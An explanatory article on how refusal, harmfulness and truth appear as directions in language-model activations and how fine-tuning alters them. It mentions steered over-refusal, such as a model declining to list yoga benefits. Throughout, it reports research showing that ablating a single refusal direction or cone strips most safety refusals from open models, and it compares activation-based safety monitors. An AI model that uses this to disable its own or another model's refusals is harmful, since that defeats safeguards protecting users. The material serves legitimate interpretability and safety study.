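# Does fine-tuning change the geometry of safety-relevant concepts inside language models?

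## How can a concept such as refusal have a direction inside a model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To make each prediction, the model computes long lists of numbers, which researchers can read and alter while the model runs. Some safety-relevant concepts, including refusal, harmfulness and truth, appear in these numbers as directions, in the geometric sense of an arrow in space. Fine-tuning is further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or adapts an assistant to a new job. It changes the model's weights, the learned values used to compute those lists of numbers, so it may also change the geometry of these concepts.

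### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

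x ← x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens), then x ← x + MLP(x)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far, and layers pass information to one another through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vector at a given layer for a given token is called an activation, written h below.

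Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no preferred axes. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate, such as number 512, to mean anything, so researchers look for directions that combine coordinates. Two models trained separately from scratch share no axes, so the angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other means little. Comparing directions in a fine-tuned model and its parent is reasonable because the fine-tuned model starts from the parent's weights, but a rotated direction does not by itself prove that behaviour has changed.

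### A direction from two averages

Suppose a model's activations had only two dimensions. Three harmful requests give the activations (4, 6), (5, 4) and (3, 5), and three harmless ones give (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 4), the difference in means. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing it by 5 gives r = (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way and has length one.

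The dot product r·h, calculated by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results, measures how far an activation h lies along r. The harmful requests score 7.2, 6.2 and 5.8, and the harmless ones score 2.2, 1.2 and 0.8, so any threshold between 2.2 and 5.8 separates the two groups without error. This classifier is a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates with a threshold. Researchers more often fit the weights to labelled examples. The fitted probe can then have a different direction from the difference in means, because fitting selects the weights that best predict the label.

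A direction can also serve to change the model. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activation:

h′ = h + αr

With α = 5, the harmless activation (1, 2) becomes (4, 6), which is exactly the activation of the first harmful request. A negative α pushes the other way. Directional ablation instead removes whatever component the activation has along r:

h′ = h − r(r·h), with r of length one

Ablation moves the harmful average (4, 5), where r·h = 6.4, to (0.16, −0.12). It moves the harmless average (1, 1), where r·h = 1.4, to the same point. After ablation, every activation has a component of zero along r, so a probe that uses only r gets the same value for every input. Ablation leaves the components at right angles to r unchanged. These span a single line in this toy case and all but one of several thousand dimensions in a real model.

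### Why separating two classes is not enough

A probe can succeed if some pattern in the activations correlates with the label, even if the later layers don't use that pattern. For example, if the harmful requests in a dataset are longer or ruder than the harmless ones, a probe could score well by detecting length or rudeness. Researchers therefore also run causal tests, in which they ablate or add the direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

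A direction can score well on a probe and still have no effect when removed. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for a direction behind capitulation, where a model abandons its answer under pressure, and ablated it in three models. In the first, the direction had a probe score of 0.632, well above its statistical control, but removing it changed nothing. Removing the second, which scored 0.710, also changed nothing. Removing the third, which scored 0.778, cut the number of flipped answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold score, but the first direction would have passed for a discovery if only its probe result had been reported.

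*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations into smaller features and sorted them by whether the probe used them, the model used them, or both. Ablating the shared features flipped the model's output much more often than ablating equally large sets of random or probe-only features. The probe-only features affected the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. One remedy, tested in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), is to confine the probe to directions shown to affect later computation. Median probe accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved substantially, often to about the level of a plain difference in means. Apparently, much of what the unconstrained probe had learned was information about the data that the model did not use.

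Causal tests can also mislead, because steering a model hard enough along almost any direction will change what it writes, often by making the text incoherent. A steering result is therefore hard to interpret without a control for such side effects. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), for example, compares steering directions at a fixed level of side effects.

### The single refusal direction

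In the best-known application of these tools, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at every token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, which gave many candidate directions. They then used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose one direction per model by its causal effect. Ablating the direction had to suppress refusal and leave responses to harmless instructions nearly unchanged, and adding it had to induce refusal.

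The models normally refused almost all of 100 new harmful instructions, but ablating the direction sharply lowered their refusal rates. For Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 0.95 to 0.01, and the share that a separate safety classifier rated safe fell from 0.97 to 0.15. Adding the direction raised refusal rates on 100 harmless instructions. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

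The change was fairly specific to refusal. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests fell by less than one percent on average, though scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, dropped for every model. Ablation also disrupted predictions less than subtracting the direction did. On text that Llama 3 8B had itself written, Arditi and colleagues found that prediction loss (lower is better) rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction. This is because activations on harmless text have little of the refusal component, so ablation barely moves them, while subtraction shifts them by the full amount into a region where the model's activations seldom fall.

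Arditi and colleagues described their 2024 result as an existence proof. It shows that removing one well-chosen direction is enough to disable most refusal in these models, but not that refusal has only one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found cones of directions that control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, though steering with any of them had much the same effect. The effect of removing a direction is also not always as complete. In a replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) cut refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, with refusal of benign requests at zero before and after.

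Arditi and colleagues left open what their direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of manipulating it. They computed it by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions, so it could just as easily represent harm or danger, with refusal as a result.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal. In chat models, a template adds a few marker tokens after the user's last word to show that the assistant's turn comes next. When Zhao and colleagues left those markers out, models refused harmful instructions much less often, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms at the marker tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the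 last token of the whole prompt.

Harm and refusal coincide in ordinary data because models mostly refuse harmful instructions. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues examined the model's mistakes: harmful instructions it accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the last token of the instruction, activations for these mistakes tended to group by whether the instruction was harmful, but at the last token of the prompt they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. A difference in means gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. *HARC* (2026) has since used the same two positions to extract both directions.

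Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so comparing refusal rates doesn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and instructed the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a request about baking a cake, the model normally replies "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For harmful requests, the model normally replies "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed the reply to "No", the opposite of what a harmfulness direction should do. The refusal direction seems to promote words of refusal regardless of what they mean in context.

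A reader objected to that reading in the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, arguing that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. One author agreed that the direction's name describes its function and that the direction may work by eliciting refusal tokens directly. It remains unsettled whether models have a more abstract representation of declining.

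The harmfulness direction has critics too. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites an argument by Li and colleagues that a difference in means at the instruction token can reflect alarming words rather than harm. The refused harmless instructions count somewhat against this. Models tend to over-refuse requests that resemble harmful ones, so if wording alone set the direction, those instructions should have grouped with the harmful ones. Two directions can also be nearly perpendicular while their readings rise and fall together on real prompts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) built both readings following Zhao and colleagues and found that the refusal reading tracked the harm reading. On the refusal direction, requests that the model answered scored 2.5 to 3.1 standard deviations and requests that it refused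 scored 6.3 to 8.3, and the harm direction sorted them in much the same way. Recognising harm and refusing look distinct in their geometry and causal effects, but less clearly so on a typical request.

### The kinds of training

Pretraining on large text collections produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, and its methods differ in what the model learns from.

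In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one; direct preference optimisation (DPO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) are common methods. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from a reward model trained on human rankings, or from a rule such as whether a sum is correct. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning is SFT on answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe; *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares it with ordinary SFT and ORPO. Adversarial training teaches the model to behave well while its inputs or activations are perturbed to make it fail. *Latent Adversarial Training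 Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) explains that the perturbation can be applied to the token vectors at the bottom of the network or, in latent adversarial training, to the hidden layers.

Post-training has historically used little computation compared with pretraining. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant built on GPT-3, used 4.9 units of computation for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining. Reinforcement learning runs have grown a great deal since. Still, a ratio like that makes it plausible that fine-tuning mostly reuses directions formed during pretraining, and equally plausible that it reuses some and rebuilds others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the second pattern, with the truthfulness direction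 nearly unchanged and the refusal direction different.

The question is which kinds of fine-tuning rotate a safety-relevant direction, which concentrate the concept in fewer dimensions or layers, and which spread it over more. The answer matters to anyone who steers a model or monitors its activations, because they usually compute a direction once and keep using it. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that fine-tuning turned the difference between the averages from (3, 4) to (4, −3). This could happen without a visible change in the model's answers. The difference still has length 5, and a newly fitted probe could work as well as the old one did. But r·(4, −3) = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the old probe would now give harmful and harmless requests the same average score, and the old steering vector would be perpendicular to the difference it was meant to control.

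## How do researchers measure whether a concept is concentrated or spread out?

Researchers use "concentrated" in three senses. A concept may occupy only a few dimensions of activation space, a model may compute it in only a few layers, or only a few components, such as attention heads or MLP blocks, may write it into the residual stream. A concept can be concentrated in one sense but not another. For example, if fifty components in thirty layers all wrote refusal along the same direction, refusal would be one-dimensional but spread over most of the model.

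### Layers and components

Which layers appear most important for refusal depends heavily on the method. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights to see which ones transferred refusal, and found that they were mostly in the MLP blocks, especially in layers 8 to 11. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) scored the output channels of the MLP blocks in Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated contribution to refusal. The top fifth were mostly in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer, with few in the middle layers. The weights that transfer refusal aren't necessarily the ones that score highest within a single model, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. But neither supports a claim that refusal sits in particular layers regardless of the method used.

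*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) tests how concentrated refusal is across model components. In four open models, the researchers removed the difference-in-means direction from the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks instead of from the whole residual stream. They then dropped blocks from the intervention one at a time for as long as the effect held. Between 28% and 48% of the blocks were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the full effect. Intervening only on the remaining blocks succeeded 1.6% and 3.3% of the time in the Gemma and Phi models, but 17.8% in Mistral and 34.6% in Qwen, so refusal seems to be redundant across blocks in some models.

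Siu and colleagues also report that about half of the residual stream's coordinates are enough to preserve most of the refusal direction's effect. They kept the direction's largest coordinates, enough to account for 95% of its squared length, which took 51% to 54% of them. A direction with coordinates drawn at random from a normal distribution would need about 55%, so the result gives little support to their interpretation that refusal lines up with particular axes. Using few coordinates is also different from using few directions. For example, (0.6, 0.8) uses both coordinates of a plane but is a single direction.

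### Counting dimensions

To count dimensions, researchers stack activations as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition. This finds the direction along which the rows have the largest total squared length, then the perpendicular direction with the next largest total, and so on. The squared singular values σ₁² ≥ σ₂² ≥ … are these totals, and dividing each by their sum gives the energy shares p₁, p₂, ….

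Researchers reduce the shares to one number in several ways. The simplest is the combined share of the top k directions, which Abbas and colleagues use for latent adversarial training. Another is the number of directions needed to reach a threshold, such as 90%, though *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) points out that any threshold is arbitrary. Stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank need no threshold. All three equal k when k directions have equal shares and the rest have none, but they can differ when the shares are uneven.

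Suppose that Model A has energy shares of 0.50 and ten times 0.05, and Model B has 0.45, 0.45 and five times 0.02.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top two | p₁ + p₂ | 55% | 90% | B |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ | 2.00 | 2.22 | A |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σpᵢ² | 3.64 | 2.46 | B |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ) | 6.32 | 3.03 | B |

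Stable rank depends only on the largest share, so A's long tail doesn't affect it. The participation ratio and the effective rank include the tail, which holds half of A's energy. Neither ranking is wrong, because removing the best single direction would take more energy from A (50% versus 45%), while removing the best two would take more from B (90% versus 55%).

*Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) places such measures in one family, with a parameter that sets how much the small singular values count. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank if both use the same shares. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) discusses the option of computing effective rank from the singular values without squaring them. Some authors do this, so two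 published effective ranks may not be comparable.

### Centring and sample size

The result also depends on what researchers subtract from each harmful activation. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, subtracts the average harmless activation, so the average row is the difference in means. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the rows would be (3, 5), (4, 3) and (2, 4), with average (3, 4). Their stable rank is 1.04, because all three point in roughly the same direction. Centring the matrix also subtracts the average row, which leaves (0, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0). These rows have a stable rank of 1.33 and a main direction 82° away from (3, 4).

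The uncentred matrix therefore shows how much harmful requests share a single shift away from harmless ones, and the centred matrix shows how they differ among themselves. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) centres its text embeddings because the average direction would otherwise dominate. Labunets measured uncentred stable ranks of about 1 to 3 in a small OLMo 2 model, out of a possible 60 for 60 prompts. The shared shift must explain much of why these ranks are so low.

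Using few prompts lowers the participation ratio. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximation for P prompts and Q measured coordinates:

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value

With 4,096 coordinates and a true participation ratio of 50, the estimate would be about 19 from 32 prompts and about 40 from 200 prompts. Chun and colleagues offer a corrected estimator. Without it, a difference between two studies may reflect only how many prompts each used.

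### Comparing directions and subspaces

Cosine similarity compares two directions u and v by dividing u·v by the product of their lengths. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.4, an angle of 66°, indicates that two directions have something in common. (Mahalanobis cosine similarity is a variant that first rescales the space by how activations vary.)

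Comparing subspaces of more than one dimension takes more than one angle. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between the directions in each subspace that are perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The floor and a wall of a room share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°. If the columns of U and V are mutually perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles.

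Principal angles matter when two energy shares are nearly equal, as in Model B. Any two perpendicular directions in B's main plane describe it about equally well, so a tiny change in the data could turn the "top" direction by 45° while the plane stayed where it was. Judged by the cosine between the old and new top directions, this would look like a large rotation, but the principal angles between the old and new planes would be close to zero.

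### Concept cones

Energy shares describe the activations that a set of prompts happens to produce. Wollschläger and colleagues instead searched for directions by their effect on behaviour. They started from a random direction and adjusted it by gradient descent towards the same three goals that Arditi and colleagues had used to choose theirs: ablation should remove refusal and spare harmless requests, and addition should induce refusal. To go beyond one direction, they optimised several perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N that define a cone:

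r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero and not all zero

In two dimensions, the cone is a quarter of the plane. It excludes negative weights because subtracting a basis vector would push the model away from refusal. At each step, Wollschläger and colleagues tested the basis vectors and random directions between them against the three goals, adjusted the basis, and made its vectors perpendicular again.

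They tested each finished cone by sampling 256 directions from it, ablating each one separately, and recording how often the model answered harmful requests. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. However, there is no sharp cut-off for the number of dimensions. In the Qwen models, the weakest sampled directions became much less effective as the dimension grew, and this happened sooner in the smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, extra dimensions stopped helping after four.

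Basis vectors can be perpendicular without being separate mechanisms. Ablating a direction v leaves the component along a perpendicular direction r unchanged only at that point in the network, because later layers compute nonlinear functions of the whole activation and may write less along r once v is removed. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

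They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. The search still found several refusal directions when it penalized violations of this criterion. Each new direction tended to be less effective than the last, but still much more effective than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together had a larger effect, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

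This is good evidence that more than one direction controls refusal, with two reservations. The target answers for the search came from the same model with its difference-in-means direction ablated or added, so the search trained every direction to reproduce much the same outputs. A gradient search can also find a direction that changes refusal when researchers intervene on it but that the model seldom uses on its own. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that specially optimised text inputs could lower the activation along one of the independent directions, but it is not known whether ordinary requests also affect it.

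### A faster estimate

Optimising a cone for an 8-billion-parameter model takes hours on a laptop's graphics processor. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, estimates a subspace in seconds once the activations are available. The method, published in July, fits a nonlinear classifier (a recursive feature machine, or RFM) that separates harmful from harmless activations. At each activation x, it computes the gradient g(x), the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest, and then averages over all n activations:

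M = (1/n) Σ g(x) g(x)ᵀ

This matrix is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. Its top eigenvectors are the directions the classifier is most sensitive to. The method then uses M to redefine the distance between activations, refits the classifier and repeats. Winninger starts from an ordinary linear probe and combines it with the main directions of variation so that the search doesn't get stuck in one dimension.

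In Qwen 3 8B, a reasoning model, ablating the difference-in-means direction led the model to answer only 7% of harmful requests. Ablating one RFM-AGOP direction raised this to 20%, three to 62% and five to 73%, while ablating a five-dimensional cone gave 34%. Ablating up to ten random directions changed nothing. In Qwen 3 14B, ablating five RFM-AGOP directions gave only 19%. Winninger suggests that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions, but the 14B result could equally mean that the method misses the relevant directions.

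The steering results were less convincing. In Qwen 3 8B, steering with the first direction made the model refuse harmless requests. The second did so for some requests but soon made the output incoherent, the third and fourth had little effect, and the fifth had none. The eigenvalues would be the natural guide to how many directions to keep, but they did not clearly correspond to these effects. Wollschläger and colleagues require every direction in a cone to both remove and induce refusal, and only the first direction would clearly meet that standard.

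### One refusal direction or many?

The 11 directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* typically have cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, though a few pairs are almost perpendicular. If every pair had a cosine of exactly 0.5, one common direction would hold a 0.55 share of the energy and ten others would hold 0.045 each, which is nearly the profile of Model A. The stable rank would be 1.8 and the ordinary rank 11, so part of the dispute is about which number to report.

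The common direction seems to govern whether the model refuses, which would explain why steering along any of the 11 directions has much the same effect. But the chosen steering strengths may have hidden differences, because most directions made the models refuse over 90% of both kinds of request. The tail affects the reason given for refusing. Steering Gemma with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it cite its own limitations in every refusal, while directions from safety categories mostly made it cite harm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar split between refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety.

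Ablation distinguishes the directions more clearly. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating a direction computed from a single category reversed between 0% and 14% of refusals in a mixed test set, while ablating one computed from all 11 categories reversed 81%. In Llama 3 8B, the single-category directions reversed 14% to 39%, and the combined direction reversed 70%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also decomposed the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. It found a small core of features that the categories share and many others specific to one or a few categories.

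In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest subspace that gives full control over a behaviour. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if adding and ablating both become more effective up to t dimensions and improve little beyond that. They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For refusal of harmful requests, one dimension was enough in both models.

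Several directions worked about equally well in the Qwen model. In Llama, directions from averaging or from an uncentred decomposition gave effective control. Wang and colleagues do not list principal component analysis, which centres the data first, among the effective methods. One would expect this if centring discards the shift that matters most, as in the two-dimensional example.

Even five dimensions, however, did not give reliable control when an instruction told the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions. In Llama, ablation failed to suppress these refusals, and in Qwen it damaged the coherence of the text. Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of refusal has a richer geometry. But they computed the directions for this kind of refusal from completed answers and the safety directions from prompts, so the difference may come partly from how the directions were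 estimated.

A one-dimensional result and a five-dimensional cone can both be true of the same model, because Wang and colleagues look for the fewest directions needed, while Wollschläger and colleagues look for how many alternatives would each be enough alone. Winninger, however, found that no single direction was enough in the larger Qwen 3 models. Those are reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before answering, and Winninger used multilingual prompts. Either difference could explain the disagreement. For harmful requests to small and medium-sized chat models, the evidence favours one dominant shared direction, with weaker directions that shape the refusal or can substitute for the dominant one.

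### Variance, control and the choice of prompts

The top-k energy share is the largest fraction of the activations' squared length that ablating any k directions can remove, but it doesn't show which part of the activation later layers use. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input perfectly, one simple and one complex. Its final layer read both features in the same way, yet the simple one accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before and the complex one for only about 5%. An analysis that kept only the largest components would have missed the complex feature. It could miss a safety-relevant concept in the same way, so variance measures need a causal test alongside them, as probes do.

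The types of prompts compared can change the answer even when the model stays the same. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* repeatedly drew 32 refused harmful prompts and 32 answered harmless ones. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with a reference direction from thousands of prompts, so sampling error was small. Replacing the harmful prompts with harmless ones that the model had wrongly refused reduced the similarity to about 0.10.

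The variety of requests within each group also matters. Winninger found that linear probes on Qwen 3 8B separated harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy on a narrow, mostly English set dominated by cybersecurity, but did much worse on a broader set in four languages. Some of that gap may come from how the data was made, since a language model wrote the harmless counterparts and the translations. Classifications by Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, matched the labels for 91% of the English pairs and about 82% of the multilingual ones.

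Labunets showed that the choice of prompts can change stable rank even when the model's weights stay the same. The experiment used nine sets of 80 harmful prompts, all of which the model refused, and the number of different opening tokens among the refusals ranged from 1 to 16 across the sets. As the variety of openings increased, stable rank rose in the middle and late layers, and ablating the single difference-in-means direction became somewhat less effective. A higher stable rank after fine-tuning is therefore evidence of a change in the model only if both measurements use the same prompts and the same centring. Even then, fine-tuning may change which of those prompts the model refuses, so the same set can contain a different mix of refusals before and after.

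## What changes inside a model between pretraining and the finished chat version?

The most direct way to see what changes is to compare the activations of a base model and its chat version on the same prompts. Du and colleagues did this for factual knowledge, truthfulness and refusal. Their main models were the base, supervised fine-tuned (SFT) and fully post-trained (Instruct) versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For refusal, they used the Llama models and the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B.

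Other researchers made these SFT models by training the base models on Tulu, a public collection of instructions and answers, while Meta and Mistral trained the Instruct models separately, on their own data. A difference between the SFT and Instruct models may therefore come from the data rather than the later training stages. The OLMo models allow a cleaner comparison because checkpoints from each training stage are public.

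### Where models store facts

Du and colleagues used causal tracing to locate factual knowledge. They paired a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with a false one that differed only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the true statement and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the false statement, replacing the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. If the model answered "TRUE" instead of "FALSE", that activation carried the relevant fact. They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the model stores such facts.

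In the Llama family, the base map correlated with the SFT and Instruct maps at 0.979 to 0.998 across seven datasets. For Mistral, the correlations were 0.968 to 0.999, except for one of −0.08. In that case, the SFT model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% even for false statements, so there was little for tracing to detect.

These correlations make the maps look slightly more alike than they are. Replacing activations mattered mainly at the subject, the object and the last token, and the analysis set the lower half of the scale to zero, so many points match only because they are zero in both maps. Individual points still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

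Two models can also store facts in similar locations but represent them differently. When Du and colleagues copied activations from a base model into its post-trained version, the answer almost always changed as expected, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-trained models could apparently still use the base model's representations of facts, but had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use.

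### Truth directions survive, refusal directions change

Du and colleagues computed a truthfulness direction for the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama by taking the difference between mean activations on true and false statements. The three directions had high cosine similarity with one another. The researchers also trained probes on five datasets and tested them on a sixth. On the Instruct model's activations, the base model's probe was between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the Instruct model's own probe. On statements about cities, for example, the base model's probe was 95.9% accurate and the Instruct model's was 94.7% accurate.

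The base model's direction also worked for steering the Instruct model. Du and colleagues measured how much of the possible change from "TRUE" to "FALSE", or the reverse, an intervention achieved. On the cities dataset, the base direction scored 0.90 in the Instruct model, and the Instruct model's own direction scored 0.88. The gap was no larger than 0.04 on any dataset, and the results for Mistral were similar. The evidence covers simple factual statements, which are a much easier case than deception or sycophancy.

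The base model's refusal direction, by contrast, had a very low cosine similarity with both the SFT and the Instruct refusal directions. The table shows how many of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests the Llama models refused. Du and colleagues ablated refusal directions on the harmful requests and added them on the harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful: unaltered | Harmful: own direction ablated | Harmful: base direction ablated | Harmless: unaltered | Harmless: own direction added | Harmless: base direction added |
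|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 17% | same as own | 1% | 59% | same as own |
| SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |

In the Instruct model, the base direction had almost no effect. Ablating the SFT direction, however, cut refusal of harmful requests to 36%, and adding it made the model refuse 98% of harmless ones. A direction from one team's fine-tuned model thus largely worked in a model that another team had trained from the same base.

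The 85% in the SFT row is an exception to the poor transfer. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is easier to push into refusing, and that preference tuning reduced this tendency in Instruct. Because the two models have separate training histories, the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

The low cosine may also exaggerate how much the refusal direction changed. Ablating the base direction barely reduced refusal even in the base model, from 21% to 17%. Since that model answered most harmful requests, its difference in means probably reflects harmful subject matter more than the decision to refuse.

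The selection procedure also took the directions from the fourth-to-last token in the base model, the second-to-last in SFT and the last in Instruct. The base model's template is short, so its fourth-to-last token falls at or near the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness represented separately from refusal. The comparison may therefore be partly between harmfulness in one model and refusal in another.

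Qwen and Gemma avoid that problem, because the procedure chose the same layer and token position in the base and chat versions of each model. In Qwen, ablating the base direction cut the chat model's refusals from 85% to 13%, while ablating the chat model's own direction cut them to 4%. Du and colleagues count this as a failed transfer, although the base direction achieved most of the reduction that the chat direction did. In Gemma, ablating the base direction reduced refusals only from 98% to 87%, while ablating the chat model's own direction eliminated them. Adding the base direction had a weak effect in both models, raising refusals of harmless requests to 27% in Qwen and 9% in Gemma, compared with 68% and 75% for the chat directions.

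### Base models already refuse

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested the reverse transfer, from chat to base. They gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. These models refused 48% on average, against 90% for the chat versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. Adding a refusal direction from either the base model or its chat version raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88%. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating either direction almost eliminated these refusals.

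For Gemma, then, the chat direction works in the base model, but the base direction works poorly in the chat model. A likely explanation is that steering depends on how later layers respond to a shift in activations, while the difference in means depends on the shift that harmful prompts produce in earlier layers. If the base model's later layers can already turn a certain shift into refusal, post-training may mainly train earlier layers to produce that shift whenever a request is harmful. The chat direction would then work in both models, but the difference in means computed in the base model would be a poor estimate of it. The angle between the two directions can't explain the asymmetry, since it is the same whichever model comes first.

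Neither study tested this explanation, and their methods differ. Kissane and colleagues adjusted the strength of the added vector, while Du and colleagues added it at its original length. If harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together in a base model, its vector is shorter, and adding it unscaled shifts the model's activations less. This could explain some of the weak results from addition, but not the failed ablation in Gemma.

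LLaMA 1 7B behaved differently from Qwen and Gemma. Adding refusal directions made the base model refuse, but ablating them did not significantly change its refusal rate. Its refusals were short and blunt, and when steered with its own direction it often replied that it did not understand. Vicuna, its chat version, gave long moral explanations. Ablation worked in Vicuna with the chat model's direction but not with the base model's. Post-training seems to have built more of the refusal mechanism in Vicuna than in the Qwen or Gemma chat models.

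One possible reason is that LLaMA 1's training data predates ChatGPT, while later web text contains many chatbot refusals. A commenter on the post also pointed out that Qwen's developers had added instruction data and text from earlier Qwen models to the next generation's pretraining data. Recent base models may therefore refuse partly because they copy post-trained models. Kissane and colleagues replied with a test of Pythia 12B, which was pretrained on an older public text collection called the Pile. It refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt began by describing a polite, helpful assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were statements that it was incapable. So a base model can refuse some requests without training on chatbot data, but how often it refuses depends heavily on whether the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant.

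### What safety training does to the weights

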